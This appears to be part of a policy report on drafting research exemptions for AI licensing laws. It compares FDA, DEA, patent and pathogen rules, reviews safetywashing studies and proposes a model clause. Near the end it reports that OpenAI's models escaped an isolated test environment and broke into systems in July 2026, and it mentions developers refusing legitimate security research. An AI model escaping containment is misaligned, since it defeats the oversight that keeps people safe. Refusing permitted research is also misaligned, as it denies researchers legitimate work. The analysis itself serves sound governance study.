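US law lets a company or researcher test an unapproved drug in people under an investigational new drug application (IND). The application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes animal safety data, details of how the drug is made and a plan for the trial. The trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a hold. An ethics board must also approve the trial.

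The applicant doesn't need a letter of approval, so the FDA can't stop a trial just by failing to reply. Once an IND is in effect, its sponsor can add another study after sending the FDA its plan and getting ethics approval, without waiting another 30 days. Experiments in test tubes or laboratory animals need no IND, although suppliers must label the drug as not for human use.

An AI licensing law could use the same default, which would protect small laboratories from indefinite delay. A single filing could cover a series of fine-tuning experiments. The law could also follow the FDA in regulating exposure instead of creation, so that researchers could build and study a risky model on an isolated machine without permission but would have to file before connecting it to outside systems.

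The comparison is weaker for the review itself. FDA staff can judge a proposed dose against animal data and decades of experience with other drugs. AI regulators have much less basis for predicting a large model's behavior from a smaller one's. The people most at risk in a drug trial have also agreed to take part, whereas a model that escaped could harm people who had not. A regulator might therefore want more than 30 days to review the most dangerous tests.

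### Schedule I drugs: registering researchers

The Controlled Substances Act puts drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use in Schedule I, which includes heroin and LSD. To study one, a researcher must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Health officials review the researcher's qualifications and the merits of the study, and the DEA checks that nobody is likely to steal or divert the drug. A trial in people usually needs an investigational new drug application (IND) as well.

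Registration has been slow. Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told a House committee in January 2020 that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2017 that the Schedule I classification was one of the barriers to cannabis research.

One trial of marijuana for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder got FDA clearance in 2011 but didn't get final DEA approval until 2016. Registration explains only part of that delay, because marijuana studies at the time also needed a separate public health review, and a single farm at the University of Mississippi supplied all the marijuana researchers could legally use. It is hard to know how many researchers chose an easier subject instead of applying.

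Congress changed the process for approving marijuana research with the Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act, which became law in December 2022. Officials now have 60 days to approve a complete application or ask for more information, and 30 days to decide once they receive that information. If the FDA or a federal research funder has already reviewed and allowed the study, the researcher mainly has to show adequate safeguards against diversion.

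Deadlines alone may not be enough. The DEA's regulations already set deadlines totaling less than six weeks for most laboratory studies, but when a deadline passed, the researcher still didn't have permission to start. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 changed this for some Schedule I research. A researcher already registered for a Schedule I or II drug can now begin 30 days after sending a notice if an investigational new drug application covers the study or certain federal agencies fund it.

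Registering people and premises could help protect dangerous model weights, because officials could check who has access and how a laboratory stores them. But a drug is in Schedule I partly because it has no accepted medical use, and the restrictions slow the studies that might establish one. A law that required a licence to study certain models until someone proved them safe would likewise slow the research needed to lift that requirement.

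Deciding what to list would be harder for AI. A chemist can usually check whether a compound is in Schedule I, but there is no similar reference for what a newly fine-tuned model can do.

### A patent exemption that courts widened

Courts can also broaden research exemptions. In 1984 Congress protected drug developers from patent claims when they use an invention "solely for uses reasonably related to the development and submission of information" to a drug regulator. It mainly wanted to let generic drug makers test their versions before the original patents expired. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the exemption also covered medical devices.

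*Merck KGaA v. Integra Lifesciences* (2005) concerned research at a much earlier stage. The German company Merck had paid the Scripps Research Institute to study small proteins that might stop tumours from growing new blood vessels. Integra owned patents on related proteins and sued, and a jury awarded it $15 million. An appeals court then held that the exemption didn't cover this kind of search for a promising drug, because its results would not go to the FDA.

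The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading and held that the exemption can cover laboratory and animal experiments, including those on compounds that never reach a human trial. The researcher must have a reasonable basis to believe that the compound might work through a particular biological process, and the experiment must be the kind that would be appropriate to include in an FDA submission if it succeeded. The exemption does not cover basic research on a compound done without any intention of developing a particular drug.

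The court in *Merck* recognised that researchers can't know beforehand which experiments will succeed. The same is true of AI evaluation, where a team may try twenty tests and put three in its safety report. If a law protected work "reasonably related" to such a report, a court could follow *Merck* and protect all twenty. An interpretability study of how models do arithmetic would probably be too loosely related to any safety report to qualify.

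A company with an obvious commercial interest was able to use the American patent exemption despite the word "solely". This somewhat supports letting company safety teams use the EU AI Act's "sole purpose" exemption, although American patent cases have no authority in Europe.

Researchers doing dangerous AI work cannot count on courts to read exemptions as broadly. A patent owner loses money when a court reads a patent exemption too broadly, but the same mistake with a safety law could expose the public to a model that the legislature meant to control. Courts are also slow to widen exemptions. The Supreme Court ruled nine years after Integra sued.

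### Pathogens: when defensive research creates the hazard

Some pathogen research, known as "gain-of-function" research, makes a virus or bacterium more dangerous so that scientists can learn what to watch for or test a vaccine against it. Of the research discussed in this section, it is the closest parallel to training model organisms in AI, whereas a gas-mask test uses a poison that already exists.

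American policy first defined risky research with lists. The government's 2012 policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could misuse, covered 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment. In 2014 officials paused funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and in 2017 they adopted a framework for reviewing research on potential pandemic pathogens, as Reason (2025) recounts.

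The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined and extended these rules. Research fell into its first category only if it met three tests:

1. It involved a listed agent or toxin.
2. Experts would reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment.
3. Someone could misuse the results to cause serious harm with little or no modification.

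An outcome was "reasonably anticipated" if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", so possible but highly unlikely results did not count. A second category covered work expected to create or use especially dangerous pandemic pathogens, whether or not they were on a list. The policy allowed both kinds of research once officials had approved a plan to reduce the risks.

Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance. The policy never took effect. President Trump signed a replacement order on May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to start and after institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

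That order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), did not list the agents it covered. It called for suspending federally funded research that made an infectious agent or toxin more dangerous, could have "significant societal consequences" and was meant to produce, or did produce, any of seven outcomes. Experts quoted in *Science* the next day called the wording vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

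The National Institutes of Health (NIH) carried out the suspension. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated June 18, gave grant holders until June 30 to review all their projects and ruled out requests for exceptions. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. NIH flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter.

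The American Society for Microbiology, writing for 40 organisations in ASM (2025), complained that the order's effects were "far broader than intended". It reported that NIH had stopped tuberculosis experiments that had been standard practice for more than 40 years. These groups have an interest in keeping research funded, but the change in definitions supports their account. The 2024 policy had left tuberculosis bacteria off the list for its first category. The order removed the list, and the outcomes it covered included resistance to useful drugs, which tuberculosis researchers often study by growing resistant bacteria.

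The order required a permanent policy within 120 days, by early September 2025. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which changed the scope again, is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

| | 2024 policy | May 2025 order | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Listed agents and toxins, plus pathogens with pandemic potential | Any infectious agent or toxin | Any biological agent |
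| Link to a dangerous outcome | Reasonably anticipated to cause it, or does cause it | Seeks or achieves it | Seeks it, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it |
| Consequence | Review, then approval of a plan to reduce risks | Suspension of federal funding | No federal funding; "potential" cases need outside review |

A project with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome can't get federal money, but one that "could potentially" lead to that outcome may get it after review. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk". The microbiologists' response, ASM (2026), called the difference between the two categories "ambiguous as written". Lipsitch, who had praised the 2024 policy, thought officials could apply this one in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His criticism is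 more telling than the microbiologists' because he supports tighter rules.

A list may miss a new or engineered pathogen, which is a good argument for dropping it. But the 2024 policy had largely dealt with this problem through its second category, and researchers could still look up most of the agents in its first category.

If researchers find that their work may meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop immediately and notify officials within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they and their institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A cautious university might therefore turn down a useful project that officials would have allowed.

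The 2025 suspension may not have ended either, because it continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new review process. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that implementation was due in mid-November 2026, and the deadline for new grant terms is in January 2027.

An AI law covering any experiment that "seeks or achieves" a deceptive model would include most research on model organisms of deception. The tuberculosis suspensions suggest that officials might not read such a law narrowly, even when the researchers' purpose is plainly defensive. A clause covering a "substantial risk" of deception would apply even more widely, because ordinary training can produce harmful behaviour that nobody intended.

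The 2026 policy would help AI researchers in one respect: it doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. A federally funded red team can therefore ask a model to design a dangerous virus, but the policy applies if the team proposes to make the virus and test the design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that under the policy, the White House science office will also convene a group to monitor AI's use in biology.

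A line between designing and making would be harder to draw for AI, because the model is already a computer file. The nearest equivalent is probably the line between models that are isolated from networks and models that are connected to them. A deceptive model with no network connection can't spread by itself as a virus can, which is a reason to regulate most model organisms less strictly than dangerous pathogens.

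Still, weights are more like viruses than chemicals in that they can be copied. Under the separate federal rules on "select agents", a researcher can hold up to a gram of the toxin ricin without registering, but the rules have no exempt quantity for a listed live virus, because a tiny sample can grow into a large one. A similar law for AI would have to control who can copy the weights, since the size of the original sample wouldn't matter.

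The pathogen policy also fits AI poorly because it applies mainly through federal grants, while private companies pay for most frontier AI development. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must also report its privately funded work in the covered categories, but one that takes none is only encouraged to follow the rules. An AI policy designed this way would cover a university laboratory with a federal grant but not the largest developers.

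Institutions covered by the policy must also set up a review committee with at least five qualified members, none of whom has a conflict of interest in the research it reviews. A large university can do this easily, but a six-person AI safety institute would have to find most of its reviewers elsewhere. An AI law with this requirement would therefore need to let small groups share a committee.

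## How a research exemption for AI could be written

A legislature that wants to exempt safety research from an AI law can define the exempt work in six main ways: by its purpose, the institution doing it, the type of activity, the amount of compute it uses, the conditions of access, or notice to an official.

To compare them, suppose a state forbids anyone to train, alter or run a frontier model without official approval, and counts the original training compute against anyone who alters a model. Three projects would then need an exemption:

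- **University.** A research group takes an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^21 so that it deceives its users in experiments.
- **Nonprofit.** An evaluator tests an unreleased model on the developer's servers for six weeks, under a confidentiality agreement.
- **Company.** A frontier developer trains a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $220 million at the chip price assumed earlier. It describes the run as research into overseeing more capable AI.

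### Six ways to define exempt research

A purpose test comes closest to how researchers describe their own field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the idea that a project belongs to AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from AI systems. Such a test would exempt anyone with that aim, whoever employs them, but not someone who is simply curious about how a network does arithmetic. The evidence of purpose would be research plans, grant applications and emails. A commenter on the online post *Defining alignment research* objected that under a definition based on aims, one could read all of Chris Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether it counted. The company in the third case could easily write a research plan that states a protective aim. A "sole purpose" test is stricter, but it could also exclude the nonprofit, since the developer will use the results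 to improve a product.

Institutional status is much easier to prove, but a university-only exemption like New York's leaves out nonprofits and a lot of company research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, so companies wrote more than a third of them. A company could also exploit the exemption by paying a university laboratory to do the work, which is the arbitrage described earlier.

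A list of exempt activities, such as evaluation, red-teaming and interpretability, applies equally to all employers, and logs and code provide evidence of what a team did. Its main weakness is that it goes out of date as research changes. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), research on interpretability and understanding fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. A list written in 2020 would therefore fit the field badly now. A broad entry such as "alignment training" would also cover much of what a company does to make a chatbot commercially successful.

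A compute limit is fairly easy to check using chip bills and training logs. It exempts every small project, including commercial ones, but excludes large projects, however good the researchers' motives. A developer could try to split one long run into several short ones, so the limit has to apply to their combined compute.

Conditions of access concern where the model runs and who can reach it. They suit groups that have secure servers, and evaluators who work on the developer's machines. But a small laboratory may be unable to afford the security, and nobody who posts weights can meet the conditions. An inspector or auditor would have to check compliance. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes leaks by outside evaluators as unlikely but possible, and suggests borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as dividing sensitive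 duties among several people. These conditions won't stop the company in the third case, which probably has better security than either of the others.

Under a notice rule, anyone who files may start work, and the receipt proves that they filed. The rule leaves out people who don't realise that the law covers them. A vague notice is easy to write, but it still gives officials a record to compare with what the researcher later did. An amendment drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require notice only for the riskier conduct. It would protect organisations from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks in good faith, without any filing. If they agreed to delay or limit the development or release of AI, they would first have to notify the Attorney General in writing.

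In the United States, requiring notice also has a legal advantage over requiring permission. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how American law would treat limits on AI research, concludes that an approval requirement may raise procedural due process issues. A notice that takes effect on filing should mostly avoid them, because no official has to approve it.

The table applies a simple version of each test to the three projects.

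| Test for exemption | University | Nonprofit | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose is to reduce harm from AI | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if officials believe the research plan |
| An accredited university does the work | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| The work only tests, studies or fine-tunes an existing model | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt, because the model is new |
| The work adds no more than 10^22 operations | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
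| The model stays on a secure system with named users | Exempt until it posts the weights | Exempt | Exempt |
| The researcher notifies an official first | Exempt | Exempt, but a public notice could breach the confidentiality agreement | Exempt |

Only the activity and compute tests exempt the first two projects and exclude the third. The compute test is the harder of the two to get around. If the company continued training an existing model instead of starting a new one, it could call the run fine-tuning and pass the activity test, but it would still fail the compute test because the run would use 2 × 10^26 operations.

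### Telling safety research from capability research

A purpose test works only if officials can recognise safety research when they see it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested something close to this by looking at benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in a model's general ability as progress on safety. Their method had three steps:

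1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the benchmarks on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, to give each model a single capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is identical, zero if the rankings are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

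The table gives some of the results. A higher score on each benchmark means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
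| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By this measure, the first three safety benchmarks are hard to distinguish from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with capability.

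How closely calibration correlates with accuracy can depend on how calibration is measured. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. On the same set of questions, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure, root mean squared calibration error, had only a 20.1% correlation.

These figures compare models, not research projects. Capable models usually do well on TruthfulQA, but a team could still make one model more truthful without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues also left out research on transparency and on models with deliberately planted flaws (model organisms), because neither area had well-established benchmarks. Their results therefore don't show how to classify most interpretability work or research on model organisms.

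Newer studies have found more mixed results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Results on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability, sometimes negatively, than with one another. Tests of whether models refused harmful requests, and of whether they wrongly refused harmless ones, were exceptions.

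One of their examples shows why the two are hard to separate. In a question from BBQ, a popular test of bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks.

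Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the link between safety scores and general knowledge can depend on which models are in the sample. They studied R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. The benchmark's headline score was also flawed, because answering "unsafe" every time earned 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

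If a statute required applicants to show that their work improved safety but not capability, applicants could choose the benchmark, scoring rule and comparison models that suited them. Many good projects would have no score to report, because their aim is to understand a model rather than improve it.

Even with a better measure, safety and capability would still overlap, which also complicates proposals for a halt. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that advances in safety almost always bring powerful AI closer. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that some alignment techniques may make it easier for malicious people to direct a model, and suggests that technical papers include a short assessment of this risk. A law could ask researchers to include the same assessment in a notice, which would take little effort, though they would be judging their own work. *Verifying Restrictions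 on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which studies how governments could enforce research bans like those in the MIRI draft treaty, leaves open where the boundary of banned research should be.

### How an exemption could be abused

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which catalogues ways around the EU AI Act, compares the Act's research exemption with the one in international whaling rules. The whaling treaty let each government issue research permits to its own whalers, so a government that wanted the whales also decided what counted as science. Japan used the exemption to kill about 330 whales a year.

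The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic whaling programme in 2014, by twelve votes to four. The court compared the programme's design with its stated aims instead of trying to establish what Japanese officials wanted. It found, among other things, that the programme had no end date and had produced little published science, and that Japan hadn't justified the number of whales it planned to kill. A court could examine the company's training run in the same way. If the research question concerns oversight, the company should be able to explain why answering it takes 2 × 10^26 operations rather than a tenth of that.

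American patent law is a more encouraging comparison. *Red Teaming AI Policy* notes that several defendants have tried and failed to use the courts' exception for experiments to protect work that made them money. But patent owners had a strong reason to sue those defendants, and there may be no one with a similar reason to challenge an AI company working in private.

For AI, the paper expects companies to relabel product work as research, keep the results to themselves, and let models or data "leak" from research into products, especially where the same team does both. These are mostly predictions, although datasets released only for research have already been used commercially. Reputation could also make officials too trusting. Ren and colleagues observe that people often treat work as safety research just because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it.

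Conditions on size, security and release can prevent much of this without investigating anyone's motives. A compute limit excludes the $220 million run whether or not the company is sincere. Ending the exemption when a model enters a product deals with leaks from research into commercial use. Security rules reduce the harm if the researcher lied about the purpose or was honest but careless.

A size limit also excludes honest large projects, including any that need a very capable new model. Companies can still carry out these projects, but they have to apply for approval like any other developer. A project of that size can afford the application, unlike a university experiment that costs a thousand dollars in chip time.

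Some scholars would add a duty to publish. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites the view that it would be unfair for an organisation to claim a research exemption and keep its results secret. Such a duty would deny the exemption to a company that withholds its findings, but also to the nonprofit if the developer's contract forbids publication. Protecting the researcher's freedom to publish would help the nonprofit rather than punish it for a term that the developer wrote.

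### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, ask the EU to revise the AI Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. Either should settle how models differ from systems, when academic publication triggers duties, whether a licence can restrict a published model to research, and how far the exemptions apply to prohibited, high-risk and general-purpose AI. Under their proposal, researchers who still had to comply would get the privileges the Act gives small companies, such as simpler documentation, and commercial developers could not use the new rules to escape their own duties. The proposal would help the university group if it wanted to post its weights. Lighter duties are also probably easier to pass than a complete exemption.

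*Towards a European Research Freedom Act*, by Senftleben, Szkalej and colleagues, proposes a mandatory, open-ended research exemption in EU copyright law, with more flexible treatment of partnerships between public bodies and companies. The scholars also worry about contracts that override researchers' statutory freedoms, a problem the nonprofit also faces. Open-ended wording adapts to new kinds of research better than a list does, but it is less useful to a small laboratory that needs an answer this month and can't pay for a court case.

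In the United States, *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* proposes exempting academic research and fine-tuned models that use less than a set amount of additional compute. The university group would qualify for both exemptions. The nonprofit would not qualify, but it would need an exemption only if the law regulated testing.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review by the disclosure advocates disclose.io, found no safe harbour for good-faith security research in any of ten frontier AI measures from seven states. Four of the ten had become law, including one in Connecticut whose sections on frontier developers took effect on October 1, 2026. The measures don't regulate security researchers, but disclose.io is concerned that developers who must guard against cyberattacks will also refuse legitimate requests. It acknowledges that this is an inference, and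 that developers were refusing such requests before the laws existed. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, for example, safeguards on commercial models blocked its first attempts at analysis, so it used an open-weight model.

The review proposes adding a sentence to every bill saying that nothing in the act requires a developer to restrict, refuse or monitor good-faith security research on systems the user is authorised to test. It also recommends Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which requires access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation. Both changes are sensible and easy to add, but neither would help someone who studies deception, since that isn't security research on a system.

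Several proposals would protect outside testers from action by the developer rather than by the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, supported a safe harbour for independent evaluators, but the law California enacted three months later doesn't contain one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for legislation to provide the legal and technical safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues asked companies to adopt voluntarily.

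*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests protecting evaluators who have confidential access by writing a safe harbour into the evaluation agreement, which would specify the protected activities and when protection ends. This makes agreements slower and more expensive to negotiate. A small nonprofit also has little bargaining power against a frontier company, so a statutory default would serve it better. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms for ordinary accounts, which would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

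*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that large developers be required to release scaled-down models, trained like their largest ones and distilled from them. Researchers could study these models without an exemption. The paper cites evidence that safety and interpretability methods developed on small models also work on large ones. The small models would be valuable to university groups, but they wouldn't replace testing the large model itself before release.

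### An illustrative clause

The clause below limits compute, access and later use, and requires a short notice. It is part of the invented state law described above, in which "the Office" grants approvals.

> (a) A person may study, test or modify a covered model without approval while the model stays on a contained system, meaning one that only named people can use and from which the model cannot act on outside computers. (b) Modifications under this section may add no more than 10^22 operations of training compute to any one model, counting earlier additions under this section by anyone. (c) Before first modifying a model, the person must send the Office a confidential notice of who will do the work, where, and on which model. Work may begin as soon as the notice is sent. (d) Giving a person access to a model for this work is not deployment. No contract may prevent that person from publishing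 findings, except to protect trade secrets or to allow up to 90 days to fix a flaw. (e) The person must inform the Office within 72 hours if the model acts on an outside computer or if anyone obtains its weights without permission. (f) This section stops covering a person's work with a model when that person moves the model off a contained system, or uses the model or its output to build or run a product or service. Earlier work remains lawful.

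"A person" includes universities, nonprofits, companies and individuals, so nobody has to prove their status. "Study, test or modify" is general enough that it should still apply as research methods change. The phrase leaves out training a new model, so the company in the third case would need approval. The clause doesn't mention safety, so researchers don't have to prove a motive.

The limit of 10^22 operations is ten times what the university group needs and less than a ten-thousandth of what was used to train the original model. At the chip price given earlier, that much computing costs about $11,000. The limit applies to "any one model", so a team can run many separate experiments. It also counts training "by anyone", so a company can't get around it by passing a model through a series of laboratories that each add a little more training.

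The notice is confidential because a public one could reveal an unreleased model. It is required only for modification, so the nonprofit, which only runs tests, doesn't have to file one. The words "Work may begin at once" mean that researchers don't have to wait for approval, as they would with a licence.

The exemption says that lending a model to a nonprofit for research "is not deployment", so the developer doesn't have to publish a report. It covers "study" as well as testing, so it includes interpretability research, which the California and New York definitions leave in doubt. The developer can remove its trade secrets from the nonprofit's paper and ask for time to fix a flaw, but it can't suppress an embarrassing result.

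The reporting duty covers escapes even if nobody was hurt, because they are still worth knowing about. It doesn't cover deception inside the contained system, which many of these experiments are designed to produce.

Later commercial use ends the exemption from that point on, and "earlier work remains lawful" rules out retroactive penalties. "Output" means material such as transcripts and synthetic data. It isn't meant to include findings, so a company may read the university's paper and change its methods. But if the company trains its chatbot on attacks that an exempt test model wrote, it needs approval to keep using that test model. This will discourage some useful safety training. A drafter could make an exception for such training, but officials would then have to decide which training data was for safety, which the clause is designed to avoid.

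The requirement for a contained system is the weakest condition, because nobody checks the containment before work begins and the other conditions do little if it fails. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026, and a university group has far fewer security staff than OpenAI. The group could make a similar mistake in good faith and discover it only after an incident. The compute limit wouldn't help much, because removing a model's refusals takes very little training. An inspection before the first modification would catch some of these mistakes, but researchers would have to wait for the inspector, and the exemption would start to resemble the approval it replaced. Letting any group rent shared facilities that officials had already inspected would avoid most of that delay.
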